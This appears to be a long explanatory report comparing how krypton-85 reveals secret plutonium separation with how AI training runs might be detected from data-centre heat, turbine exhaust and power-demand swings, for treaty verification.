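The Soviet Union released so much krypton-85 that von Hippel's group could estimate its plutonium from the world total of the gas. A country that started a secret programme today might release only a few thousandths of an MCi for each bomb's worth of plutonium, into air that already contains krypton-85 from decades of reprocessing. Outsiders may miss the gas if the operator captures it, if the fuel is old, or if the plant is small and its plume fades into the background.

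### Capturing the gas and ageing the fuel

A plant could weaken the signal most by capturing the krypton before it releases the exhaust. Schoeppner reports that cryogenic distillation, which cools the exhaust and separates its gases by their boiling points, can remove between 99 and 99.9 percent of the krypton. Engineers have tried this only experimentally at reprocessing plants in the United States and Japan. Other methods have removed up to 99 percent in the laboratory. With 99 percent capture, a plant that separated one significant quantity of plutonium (8 kilograms) a week would release about as much krypton-85 as a plant without capture that separated one every two years.

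Schoeppner believes that no existing plant routinely captures its krypton. Capture can cause an explosion or fire, depending on the method. As in the 1950s, the equipment is also expensive and safety rules do not require it. He estimates from United Nations dose figures that all the krypton-85 now in the atmosphere would cause about 230 cancer deaths worldwide over 50 years.

The operators of a secret plant would have a stronger motive to capture krypton, but they could not buy a proven system for doing so. Schoeppner expects any such system to be a prototype that might slow the plant down and leak. A leak could release weeks of stored krypton at once, which would be easier to detect than the routine plume. The obstacles to hiding krypton-85 this way are therefore engineering and cost, which a well-funded state might overcome.

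Letting the fuel age before reprocessing is much less effective than capturing the krypton-85. Ten years of storage removes about half of the gas, and matching 99 percent capture would take about 70 years. The type of fuel also matters. Fuel from a heavy-water reactor run to make weapon-grade plutonium contains about 17 TBq of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium when it leaves the reactor. Power-station fuel contains at least 32 TBq per kilogram when it leaves the reactor, and takes about ten years in storage to fall to roughly the same level.

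A country can also avoid the emission altogether by enriching uranium in centrifuges instead of making plutonium.

### The background since the 1980s

At the start of 1984, sea-level air in the northern hemisphere contained about 0.74 becquerels of krypton-85 per cubic metre. *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85* (Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker, 2015) gives 2006 averages of 1.5 for the northern hemisphere and about 1.3 for the southern. Most of the growth came from civilian plants that reprocess power-station fuel.

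The world's ten active plants released an estimated 351,000 TBq of krypton-85 in 2010. The estimates for individual plants include 226,000 TBq for La Hague in France, 48,600 for Mayak in Russia and 45,300 for Sellafield in Britain. Israel's plant at Dimona, which makes plutonium for weapons, released an estimated 576 TBq over the whole year, less than La Hague released on an average day.

The level of krypton-85 in the atmosphere stopped rising in about 2005 because decay had caught up with new releases. Schoeppner puts the total at about 5.5 million TBq (149 MCi), twice the 1984 amount. Dividing that by the average lifetime of a krypton-85 atom, 15.5 years, gives a decay of about 355,000 TBq a year, almost exactly what the ten plants released in 2010.

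The best long record comes from the German radiation protection office, whose weekly samples go back to 1973. *Half a century of Krypton-85 activity concentration measured in air* (Bollhöfer, Schlosser and colleagues, 2019) presents the measurements for central Europe. Brander, Ross and colleagues looked more closely at 2005 to 2024 in *20 years of Krypton-85 measurements revisited*, and found that the supposedly steady baseline fell slightly until 2011, rose slightly until 2017 and has fallen slightly since. These changes correlate with emissions from La Hague and Sellafield.

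Britain closed one of Sellafield's two reprocessing plants in 2018 and the other in July 2022. Sellafield Ltd's *Environmental Performance Review 2025* (2026) reports that the site's krypton-85 discharges fell significantly after the second closure. In a paper for the regulator, Sellafield Ltd (2023) argued that the site no longer needed a discharge limit for krypton-85 or the monitoring that went with it.

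The closures have barely changed the world level so far. Sellafield accounted for about 13 percent of the 2010 releases, so if the other plants carried on as before, the level would eventually fall by the same share. Only half of that fall would happen in the first 10.7 years, so the level would have dropped by a few percent by 2025. At the Jungfraujoch research station in the Swiss Alps, the baseline was about 1.36 becquerels per cubic metre in 2013, and the slight changes since then suggest it is still close to that. In the southern hemisphere, CSIRO's *Ten year time series of Kr-85 in air on the southern hemisphere* describes weekly sampling since July 2015 at Adelaide, where the level has averaged about 1.3.

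Fresh plumes from known plants keep raising the krypton-85 background by varying amounts, which makes it harder to subtract than a steady one. Schoeppner and his two co-authors assumed that an analyst could recognise a new source only if it raised the concentration at least 10 percent above the baseline. That increase is about 0.14 becquerels per cubic metre, at least 14 times the smallest concentration that current detectors can measure. Plumes from known plants regularly cause variations of this size over about 60 million square kilometres, or 40 percent of the world's land.

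### Monitoring a known plant

Measurements around working plants show how quickly the krypton-85 signal weakens with distance. Martin Kalinowski and three colleagues used weekly air samples collected at several distances from the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant in West Germany between 1985 and 1988. The table gives the lowest rate of plutonium separation that a monitor could reliably detect against today's background, as listed by Schoeppner. The figure for Tokai in Japan comes from a separate study by Scott Kemp and Clemens Schlosser.

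| Distance | Plant | Lowest detectable rate (grams of plutonium a week) | Time to separate 8 kilograms at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 km | Karlsruhe | 2 | About 80 years |
| 5 km | Karlsruhe | 40 | About 4 years |
| 40 km | Karlsruhe | 200 | About 9 months |
| 60 km | Tokai | 6,300 | About 9 days |
| 130 km | Karlsruhe | 1,000 | About 8 weeks |

Air sampling a few kilometres from the stack would detect almost any separation of a useful amount of plutonium. Farther away, local winds can affect sensitivity more than distance does. The Tokai measurements were six times less sensitive than those at Karlsruhe, although the Karlsruhe samplers were more than twice as far from the plant.

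These results show that krypton-85 monitoring is well suited to checking that a known plant has shut down. Inspectors can put stations close to the site, in the directions the wind most often blows. They need to find out only whether the plant is running, and a single clear detection would show that it is. Every change of wind gives them another chance to detect the gas. Schoeppner concludes that two or three stations would be enough for either Dimona or North Korea's plant at Yongbyon.

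For Dimona, he modelled a plant that separated 18 kilograms of plutonium a year and released its krypton-85 evenly, which is the hardest pattern to detect. A station across the border in south-western Jordan would detect it on about 10 percent of days. If the days were independent, the station would have less than a 1 percent chance of going two months without detecting the plant. The true chance is higher because the same wind often lasts several days, but a few months of clean samples would still be good evidence of a shutdown. Stations in Egypt or on the Red Sea would add coverage, and one in Israel, a few kilometres or tens of kilometres south of the plant, would be the most reliable.

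Yongbyon is harder to monitor from abroad because hills and local winds tend to keep the plume near the plant. Schoeppner estimates that the plant separates 8 kilograms of plutonium every two months while it is running. At that rate, a detector in Pyongyang, about 100 kilometres away, would pick up krypton-85 on about 15 percent of the days when the plant was releasing it, or about 18 days in a four-month run. The Russian embassy there was therefore a reasonable place for the CIA's equipment. Detectors outside North Korea would probably find nothing unless the plant separated about 8 kilograms a week, so checking a shutdown would require access to the country.

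Krypton-85 is much less useful for monitoring a plant that is allowed to operate. Winds and release patterns are too uncertain to calculate from distant samples whether the plant has separated more plutonium than it declared. Inspectors inside a plant can measure its plutonium to within about 1 percent, but a large plant might separate 10 tonnes in a year, and 1 percent of that is 100 kilograms, enough for 12 bombs.

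### Searching for an unknown plant

Searchers cannot put detectors close to a plant if they don't know where it might be. Satellites can usually identify a reactor by its shape and heat, but a small reprocessing plant can look like any other industrial building. In 2007 Israel bombed a site in Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later confirmed had been a reactor. Nobody has identified the plant that would have separated its plutonium.

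A fixed network of detectors would be expensive. The test-ban treaty's stations stand 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres apart, because radioactive xenon has little background and remains detectable over thousands of kilometres. But krypton-85 from a small plant disappears into the background within a few hundred kilometres. With stations 300 kilometres apart, an area the size of Europe would need more than 100 of them. A test-ban station costs $1 million to $2 million to build, so the network would cost at least $100 million to $200 million, before running costs.

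The alternative is to fly aircraft or drones to random places and collect air there, which also prevents the operator from knowing where the next sample will come from. The chance of success depends on the plant's footprint, the area over which its plume stands out from the background. If the footprint is *a* and the search area is *A*, each sample has a chance of *a*/*A* of landing in the plume, and the chance that at least one of *n* samples does so is

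p = 1 − (1 − a/A)ⁿ

The table shows Schoeppner's average footprints for plants that release krypton-85 every day, both now and after a hypothetical 30 years without emissions from known plants.

| Time to separate 8 kilograms | Footprint now (square kilometres) | Footprint after 30 years without emissions (square kilometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 850 | 18,000 |
| 1 month | 23,000 | 275,000 |
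| 1 week | 120,000 | 1,200,000 |

Working slowly reduces a plant's footprint by more than it reduces its output. A plant that takes a year instead of a week to separate 8 kilograms of plutonium has about one fiftieth of the output but less than one hundredth of the footprint. Searchers have 52 times as long to find the slower plant before it finishes, but the extra time does not fully make up for the smaller footprint. Without the krypton-85 already accumulated in the atmosphere, the two effects would roughly cancel, and searchers would need about the same number of samples a day for a plant of any size.

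Suppose a plant separating 8 kilograms of plutonium a month is somewhere in an area of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of the United States or China. Each sample has a 0.23 percent chance of landing in its plume, so 1,000 samples in a month, or about 33 a day, give a 90 percent chance of finding it. Schoeppner estimates about 50 a day for regions where the background fluctuates moderately. With the same effort, the chance of finding a plant that separates only 8 kilograms a year would be about 50 percent. Raising it to 90 percent would take about 150 samples a day.

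Fifty samples a day is more than 18,000 a year, and covering all the world's land at the same density would take about 750 a day. By comparison, *Assessment of emissions from noble gas background sources* (Ross and Brander, 2025) describes an analysis of just over 10,000 German samples collected over two decades.

Schoeppner and Glaser were more pessimistic in an earlier paper, *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* (2016). They concluded that only plants separating at least one significant quantity a week had a chance of being found at a feasible cost. The 2018 estimates use the footprints calculated for that paper, so the disagreement is mostly about how much sampling governments would pay for.

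The location of the plant also matters. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker simulated secret plants in three places. In South America, where the background is steady, the plume covered 175,000 square kilometres, and 1,000 samples spread over all the world's land would have had a 69 percent chance of detecting it. In central France, emissions from nearby plants hid the plume completely. The Great Plains of North America had no such plant nearby, but strong, steady winds diluted the krypton so much that it would probably have stayed hidden.

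Searchers also need permission to fly. The plume is too dilute to sample above the lowest kilometre or two of the atmosphere, so the aircraft must fly low in the country's airspace. North Korea is small enough for two or three samples a day to cover it, but only if its government let the aircraft in. The International Atomic Energy Agency's additional inspection agreements allow air sampling over wide areas in principle, if the agency's Board of Governors approves.

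### Counting atoms instead of decays

Detectors that need less air could make samples easier to collect. A litre of today's air contains about 700,000 krypton-85 atoms, but only about five of them decay in an hour, so conventional counters, which detect decays, need 200 litres or more. Atom trap trace analysis counts the atoms instead. Lasers tuned to one isotope slow and trap its atoms, and a sensor records the light each one gives off. Schoeppner expects this method to need only one or two litres of air, which a small drone could carry.

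Atom-trap analysis is accurate enough. Lu, Schlosser and colleagues (2013), in *Tracer Applications of Noble Gas Radionuclides in the Geosciences*, report that two atom-trap laboratories and a conventional one measured the same 12 samples and agreed to within 5 percent. Speed was a greater problem. At Argonne National Laboratory, each measurement took two to four hours, but the staff then had to flush the apparatus for 36 hours to remove leftover krypton. One trap could handle about 120 samples a year, so a search that collected 50 a day would have needed about 150 traps. Schoeppner assumes that newer instruments will manage six to eight samples a day, in which case seven or eight instruments would be enough. A group at Hamburg University was building a trap specifically to monitor reprocessing, with a light source intended to avoid contamination from earlier samples.

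A more sensitive detector does not remove the background, but plant operators could help by publishing when they release krypton-85 and how much, so that analysts could calculate the plumes and subtract them. Brander and colleagues are testing this approach with detailed emission records that La Hague provided for 2006 to 2013. They use wind models to work out how much of the krypton in each weekly sample came from that plant, then check whether the closure of Sellafield is visible in the rest. They do not yet know whether the same technique could identify a new plant.

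Ending reprocessing everywhere would help more, but slowly. Schoeppner calculates that searchers would need about 20 percent fewer samples once the fresh plumes had gone, 60 percent fewer after ten years and 90 percent fewer after 30. The background could also grow again, for example if Japan's large plant at Rokkasho operated at full scale.

### The second North Korean plant

In the summer of 2003, American officials thought that krypton-85 had revealed a secret plutonium plant in North Korea. The country had expelled international inspectors at the turn of the year. It had about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage at Yongbyon, containing 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. On 8 July its diplomats told American officials in New York that it had reprocessed all the rods.

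The first reports of krypton pointed to the known plant at Yongbyon. On 14 July, the *Washington Times* (2003) wrote that Japanese media, citing American sources, had reported krypton near the site. Six days later, the *New York Times* article *North Korea Hides New Nuclear Site, Evidence Suggests* (Sanger and Shanker, 2003) reported that sensors on North Korea's borders had detected raised levels of krypton-85. Computer analysis of the winds appeared to rule out Yongbyon as the source and pointed to a second plant, perhaps inside a mountain.

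Other evidence made this plausible. The Yongbyon plant seemed to have run only occasionally, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that it had processed every rod. North Korea had thousands of underground military and industrial sites and often built important facilities in duplicate. A South Korean intelligence agent of unknown reliability also reported a second plant north-east of Yongbyon. But one senior American official called the evidence "very worrisome, but still not conclusive", and the intelligence agencies were wary of another mistake after the controversy over their claims about Iraq.

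PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Reportedly Operating Secret Nuclear Facility* (2003) reported the next day that South Korean officials had played the story down. In *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, a briefing for Congress dated 29 July, Squassoni (2003) said that krypton measurements suggested some reprocessing had taken place but that its location was uncertain. In October, Secretary of State Colin Powell said the United States had no evidence that North Korea had reprocessed the rods, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says Fuel Rods Processed for Nuclear Bombs* (2003).

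North Korea had almost certainly separated plutonium from the spent fuel rods at Yongbyon. In January 2004 an unofficial American delegation found the storage pool there empty. Siegfried Hecker, a delegation member and former director of Los Alamos, later wrote that his hosts had shown him plutonium metal separated from the rods, and that North Korea used the plutonium in its first nuclear test, in 2006.

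The known plant at Yongbyon could have reprocessed all 8,000 rods by itself. Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2007) gives the North Korean account, in which the plant ran continuously from mid-January to the end of June 2003 and could process 110 tonnes of fuel a year. At that rate, it would have processed about 50 tonnes, the weight of the 8,000 rods, in those five and a half months. The same briefing calls the American krypton results "largely inconclusive". Nobody has publicly confirmed a second plutonium plant. The briefing does not mention one, and Schoeppner's 2018 list of the world's reprocessing plants includes only Yongbyon for North Korea.

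The modelling of Yongbyon suggests why the inference was weak. Separating 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium in that time means 150 to 180 grams a day, about a sixth of the rate at which Schoeppner would expect detectors outside the country to pick up the plume. The fuel had also been out of the reactor since 1994, so more than 40 percent of its krypton-85 had decayed. The border sensors may have been more sensitive than he assumed, but they were probably measuring small rises above a fluctuating background. The plant might have been releasing gas on any day for months, and tracing such a signal back through mountain winds could easily have put the source in the wrong valley.

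## What physical emissions does AI training produce?

Training an AI model mainly gives off heat. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it takes many chips weeks or months. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which water or air carries to cooling equipment outside the building. Some sites also burn gas to make their own electricity, which produces exhaust. Because thousands of chips work in step, a site's power demand can also rise and fall every few seconds.

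Training makes no new substance that could reveal it the way krypton-85 can reveal plutonium separation. Data centres emit heat, exhaust and noise, but so does every kind of industry. A data centre also gives off the same heat per unit of electricity whether its chips are training a model or running a finished one to answer requests (inference).

### The heat of a single run

The energy a training run uses is

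energy = operations ÷ (operations per joule × share of peak speed) × building overhead

An operation is one addition or multiplication, and a joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. Chips reach only a share of their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Building overhead is the whole site's electricity use divided by that of its computers. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that servers use 60 to 90 percent of a data centre's electricity, which implies an overhead between about 1.1 and 1.7.

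One example is a training run of 10²⁷ operations (a thousand trillion trillion) on NVIDIA's H100, the chip that the research group Epoch AI uses as its unit of computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the chip's peak speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives its rated power as 700 watts. The rest of the server and the site's other computing equipment also use power. For servers without NVIDIA chips, Epoch AI accounts for this by multiplying chip power by 1.74, a factor based on a newer NVIDIA system. As an approximation, the same factor gives 1,218 watts per H100, or 1.62 trillion operations per joule at peak speed.

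If the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed and the building overhead is 1.3, the run uses

10²⁷ ÷ (1.62 × 10¹² × 0.4) × 1.3 = 2.0 × 10¹⁵ joules

This is about the energy of a 480-kiloton explosion, spread over the length of the run. Over 90 days (7.78 million seconds), the average power is 257 megawatts (MW), and the run needs about 162,000 chips. The table repeats the calculation for a chip that performs twice as many operations per joule.

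| | H100 | Chip twice as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule at peak speed | 1.62 trillion | 3.25 trillion |
| Total heat (joules) | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Average power over 90 days | 257 MW | 129 MW |
| Average power over 180 days | 129 MW | 64 MW |

The same training gives off half as much heat on the newer chip as on the H100, so heat is a poorer measure of training than krypton-85 is of plutonium. Nuclear physics largely fixes the ratio of krypton-85 to weapon-grade plutonium, while the heat from each operation depends on the chip and the software, which both keep changing. A measurement of 129 MW for 90 days could correspond to 10²⁷ operations on the newer chip or half as many on the H100.

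### Counting fans from orbit

Nobody needs to measure the heat itself to estimate how much a site can give off, because the equipment that removes it is usually visible from above. Epoch AI's analysts use satellite photographs to identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans. They convert these into cooling capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. Then

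IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical power available to the computing hardware. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, compared with about 212 MW calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

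The method is usually less exact. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When the analysts took the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an impossible 1,500 MW. Some Amazon buildings have no visible fans, although they can hold tens of thousands of chips. For these sites, analysts have to use permits, company statements or chip counts.

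Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first in November, at about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which had led in September, was second at 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third at 824 MW. The first two differ by about 10 percent, which is within the margin of error, so their order is uncertain. At full load, either site would give off at least as much heat as the first Soviet plutonium reactor did in its later years.

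These figures are capacities. They show that a data centre exists and roughly how large a computing load it could support, but not whether its chips are busy, because a fan looks much the same in a photograph either way. The run in the 257 MW example needs about 198 MW of IT power, so Colossus 2 could hold four such runs at once but might be running none. Epoch AI points out that owners can divide a site among many users and tasks.

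Epoch AI's estimates for a single site can cover a wide range. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports estimates of roughly 200 to 500 MW for the older Colossus 1 site, also in Memphis, which had a published capacity of 300 MW. Epoch AI's database is also incomplete, with an estimated coverage in December 2026 of 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

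### Thermal images

A thermal camera can show whether equipment is running. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which was opposing an air permit for Colossus 1, arranged a flight over the site, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now called SpaceXAI). Photographs showed 35 gas turbines. The mayor of Memphis then said xAI had told him that only 15 were operating. A second flight a few days later carried a thermal camera, which recorded significant heat from 33 of the 35, according to the center's *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* (2025).

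Journalists did much the same with a drone in January 2026. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that thermal footage showed 15 unpermitted turbines running at a separate gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which supplies Colossus 2. The company had parked 27 turbines there. Public records showed that 18 had run at some point since November, so a single flight gave a good idea of what was running that day but not over the whole period.

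Satellites can now produce similar images. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active. The site uses about 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. It mines bitcoin, but its chillers would remove the heat from AI training in the same way. The image is therefore evidence that the site's computers are running, but not that they are running AI. The turbine images are less direct evidence, since they show only that a site is generating electricity.

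Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious claim in *The data heat island effect*, that data centres warm the land for kilometres around. They used satellite measurements of land temperature from 2004 to 2024, on a 500-metre grid, to compare more than 6,000 sites outside dense cities before and after a data centre opened. They found that the surface was 2.07°C warmer on average after opening, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1°C. They also found an average rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometres away and some effect out to 10 kilometres.

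Waste heat is unlikely to explain most of this. A 100 MW data centre, larger than most of those built in that period, would add only about 1.6 watts per square metre if its heat spread evenly over the land within 4.5 kilometres, compared with roughly 200 from sunlight, averaged over day and night. New roofs, roads and cleared land also warm the surface, and comparing a site with its own past does not separate their effect from that of the chips. The timing is also hard to explain this way. Data centres fill with equipment over months or years, so their waste heat should rise gradually, but Marinoni and colleagues found a sudden step in the month of opening.

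### Turbine exhaust

Gas turbines give off nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when the heat of burning makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) measured these emissions at the Southaven plant with TEMPO, a NASA instrument about 36,000 kilometres above the earth. TEMPO maps nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour, in cells of 2 by 4.5 kilometres.

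A single image was too noisy, so they combined two weeks of cloud-free images at a time. They rotated each image to make the wind blow in the same direction, so that the plumes lined up and random variations partly cancelled. They then subtracted the pollution pattern from before the turbines arrived, to remove pollution from other sources in Memphis. To get the emission rate, they multiplied the amount of gas across the plume by the wind speed. They tested the method on seven power stations with instruments in their chimneys and found that its estimates had to be multiplied by 1.78 to match the measured emissions. This correction raised their average for the months after February 2026 from 489 to 870 kilograms an hour.

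The satellite first detected the plume in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms an hour. The rate peaked at about 1,250 in August 2026, when the site had 69 turbines. In late July only 14 of them had the catalytic equipment that removes most NOx. The plant's permit covers 41 permanent turbines, all with that equipment, and allows a total of about 47 kilograms an hour. Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect emissions that low. A conventional power station 1.5 kilometres away emitted only about 21 kilograms an hour over the same period.

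Gauld and colleagues estimate that the turbines without catalysts emitted 0.93 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, powering the 257 MW training run would emit about 240 kilograms an hour. The random error in one two-week estimate is about 210 kilograms an hour, so TEMPO might need several two-week periods to distinguish the plume. This method could not detect the same training run if the turbines had catalysts. A data centre that buys all its electricity from the grid produces no turbine exhaust of its own.

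Measurements near Colossus 1 were less clear. Batbaatar and colleagues, in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, studied two neighbourhoods, 4 and 11 kilometres from the site. Their computer model, based on the company's reported emissions, predicted a rise of about 1 percent in fine particles. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles after the site opened in September 2024. An independent laboratory took air samples for two days in June 2025 and found levels close to the model's predictions for several pollutants.

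TIME asked researchers at the University of Tennessee to examine satellite data on nitrogen dioxide instead. They found that since June 2024 the average concentration had risen by 3 percent and peak concentrations right around the site by 79 percent. The two results are compatible, because a plume can cause high peaks nearby while barely changing the average over a polluted city. But a few days of unusual weather can also change a peak, and Memphis has many other sources of nitrogen dioxide. The Southaven measurements are much stronger evidence, because they track one plume as the number of turbines grew.

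Exhaust shows that someone is burning fuel, but linking the Southaven plume to AI required public records of who owned the turbines and where the electricity went.

### Swings in power demand

The emission most closely tied to training is a repeated rise and fall in electricity demand. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains the cause. Each chip calculates predictions for its own portion of a small batch of training data, then works out how to adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the errors. All the chips then combine their results so that every copy of the model receives the same update. No chip can start on the next batch until this exchange is complete.

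Chips run near full power while they calculate and near idle power while they exchange results. An H100's power draw falls from about 700 watts to about 100. Allowing for losses in the power supplies, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* puts the change in demand on the grid at 667 watts per chip, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 chips. If all 162,000 chips in the example paused together, demand would fall by about 108 MW. Chips also have longer, less frequent pauses while the system saves a copy of the model.

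Choukse and colleagues recorded these swings in the power supply to racks of H100s during a large training job. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles per second. Long transmission lines and the shafts of power-station turbines have natural frequencies, some of which are in or near this range. A load that varies at one of those frequencies can build up a vibration and can damage equipment.

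Measurements from the grid are scarcer. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reviews the published records and describes three oscillations.

| Frequency | Where engineers measured it | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 hertz | On the grid, in about a year of records from Dominion, a utility in Virginia | Cycles in the data centres' computing work |
| 14.7 to 14.8 hertz | On Dominion's grid, for about two hours | Backup power units in one data centre |
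| 49 and 71 hertz | Inside a Meta data centre in 2017 | Power supplies interacting with the building's wiring |

Only the first came from computing. Its cycle of 2.5 seconds fits the pattern expected of training, but Cheerla and Yogarathnam do not say that the work was training. Dominion's engineers at first mistook it for an instability in the grid. The records show that a utility can detect a computing load from its own side of the connection, without access to the building.

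The largest disturbance data centres have caused on the grid around Virginia was not caused by training. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a power line there made the voltage drop, and protective equipment switched data centres drawing about 3,800 MW to backup power. The sudden loss of demand pushed the grid's frequency from its normal 60 hertz up to 60.092. An event like this reveals many data centres at once, but it doesn't show whether they are training, because the equipment reacts to a drop in voltage whatever the chips are doing.

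Repeated power swings are better evidence of training. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that inference does not create similar patterns. This makes sense, since user requests arrive at different times and the chips processing them do not need to pause together.

Utilities have begun to limit the swings to protect their equipment. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, allows a site no more than 10 MW of variation in any narrow band of frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. A swing is a mixture of frequencies, and the strongest one in the example would have an amplitude of about 40 MW, four times the limit.

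Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth the power demand. Software can run pointless calculations on the chips during pauses, a setting on newer chips can keep their power at or above a chosen level, or batteries or similar storage in the racks can absorb the changes. In a simulation, holding the chips at or above 90 percent of full power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. For the 257 MW run, that would remove most of the swing but add about 27 MW of heat.

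Smoothing works at full scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power demand. *EasyRider* (2026) describes rack storage that turns a sudden 80 percent drop in the chips' power into a gradual change, over tens of seconds, in the power drawn from the grid. Unlike plutonium plants, which had little reason to trap their krypton, AI companies have to suppress this signal to satisfy their electricity suppliers.

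### Electrical and acoustic noise

Power supplies also create faster electrical disturbances, such as the 49 and 71 hertz oscillations at Meta. Engineers measured these inside the building, at a switchboard and at the racks, so the measurements don't show that a signal reaches a distant receiver. The oscillations came from the design of the power system, and the same equipment could produce them during work other than AI training.

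Neighbours can hear the Southaven turbines. Krystal Polk, whose family home is across the street, told Floodlight that the noise there was ceaseless. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, compared the turbines to jet engines. Neither description includes a measurement of loudness or range, and the noise comes from generating electricity. Cooling fans also make noise, but they respond to the amount of heat they have to remove, whether it comes from training, inference or bitcoin mining.

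## Can a large AI training run be hidden?

The site of a large AI training run is hard to hide, but the training itself is easier to hide because a data centre gives off the same heat whatever its chips are computing. Air samples gave much firmer evidence about bombs and plutonium than this heat gives about AI training. The table uses six questions to compare bomb debris, the gas that leaks from uranium-enrichment centrifuges, krypton-85, and the heat of AI training.

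| Question | Bomb debris | Krypton-85 | Centrifuge enrichment | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the emission unavoidable? | In the open air, yes; underground, no | Yes, unless the plant captures it | No, leaks are very small | Yes |
| Is it peculiar to the activity? | Yes | Nearly; bomb tests and civilian plants also release it | Yes, to uranium processing | No |
| Does a stable ratio tie it to output? | Yes | Yes, for a given type of fuel | No | No |
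| Does it travel far? | Thousands of kilometres | Hundreds of kilometres as a plume, worldwide as a total | Not detectably beyond a few kilometres | No, but satellites can see it at the source |
| Does it persist? | Days to decades, depending on the isotope | Half remains after 10.7 years | Days to weeks | No |
| Is the background low? | It was in 1949 | It was in the 1950s, but not now | Probably | No |

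### Heat as evidence of training

A plutonium plant can in principle capture its krypton, and a sealed tunnel can hold most of a bomb's debris, but an AI developer cannot stop chips from giving off heat and can only choose where the heat goes. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers sites on the sea floor, where the water would carry it away. Thermal detection would probably work there only in very shallow or calm water. But the same study finds that such a site could support a run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips only under demanding conditions.

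The heat of training is no different from the heat of inference, bitcoin mining or a factory, so a sample of warm air would reveal much less than a trace of uranium can. In 1956 the CIA obtained a fur hat from a man who had recently lived in Tomsk, in Siberia. Laboratories found 50 parts per billion of uranium on its surface, slightly enriched in uranium-235. They found no uranium-236, so the uranium had not come from fallout or been through a reactor. The analyst who planned American reconnaissance of the area concluded that there was an enrichment plant nearby, and a U-2 photographed it in August 1957. The swings in a data centre's power demand are more distinctive than its heat, but operators can smooth them out.

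Heat is a poor measure of training because chips are becoming more efficient and developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes that the efficiency of training methods now triples each year. At that rate, a model that needs 257 MW for 90 days this year would need about 86 MW over the same period next year, on the same chips.

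Krypton-85 drifts to distant samplers, but the heat from a training run does not, so an observer has to look at the right building. A thermal image of that building shows exactly where the heat is coming from, whereas the world total of krypton-85 could not show where the gas was released.

The heat also leaves no lasting record. Krypton-85 stays in the air for decades, so scientists could measure production long after it had ended. Investigators couldn't tell from a data centre's temperature today what its chips were doing last year, so they would have to rely on meter readings, company files and old satellite images.

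There are also many other large sources of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, and a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Many factories give off as much heat as these computing sites.

### Hot water from plutonium reactors

Heat has been good evidence of plutonium production. Secret reactors making a tonne of plutonium a year would give off about 3,000 MW of waste heat, roughly as much as an American city of 300,000 people, according to a calculation in the 1985 Scientific American article that proposed a detection threshold for a production ban. The article reproduced infrared images, taken from an aircraft over Savannah River in August 1981, that showed hot water from two reactors flowing away in streams about 100 metres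 wide. One stream spread to 1,500 metres where it entered a swamp.

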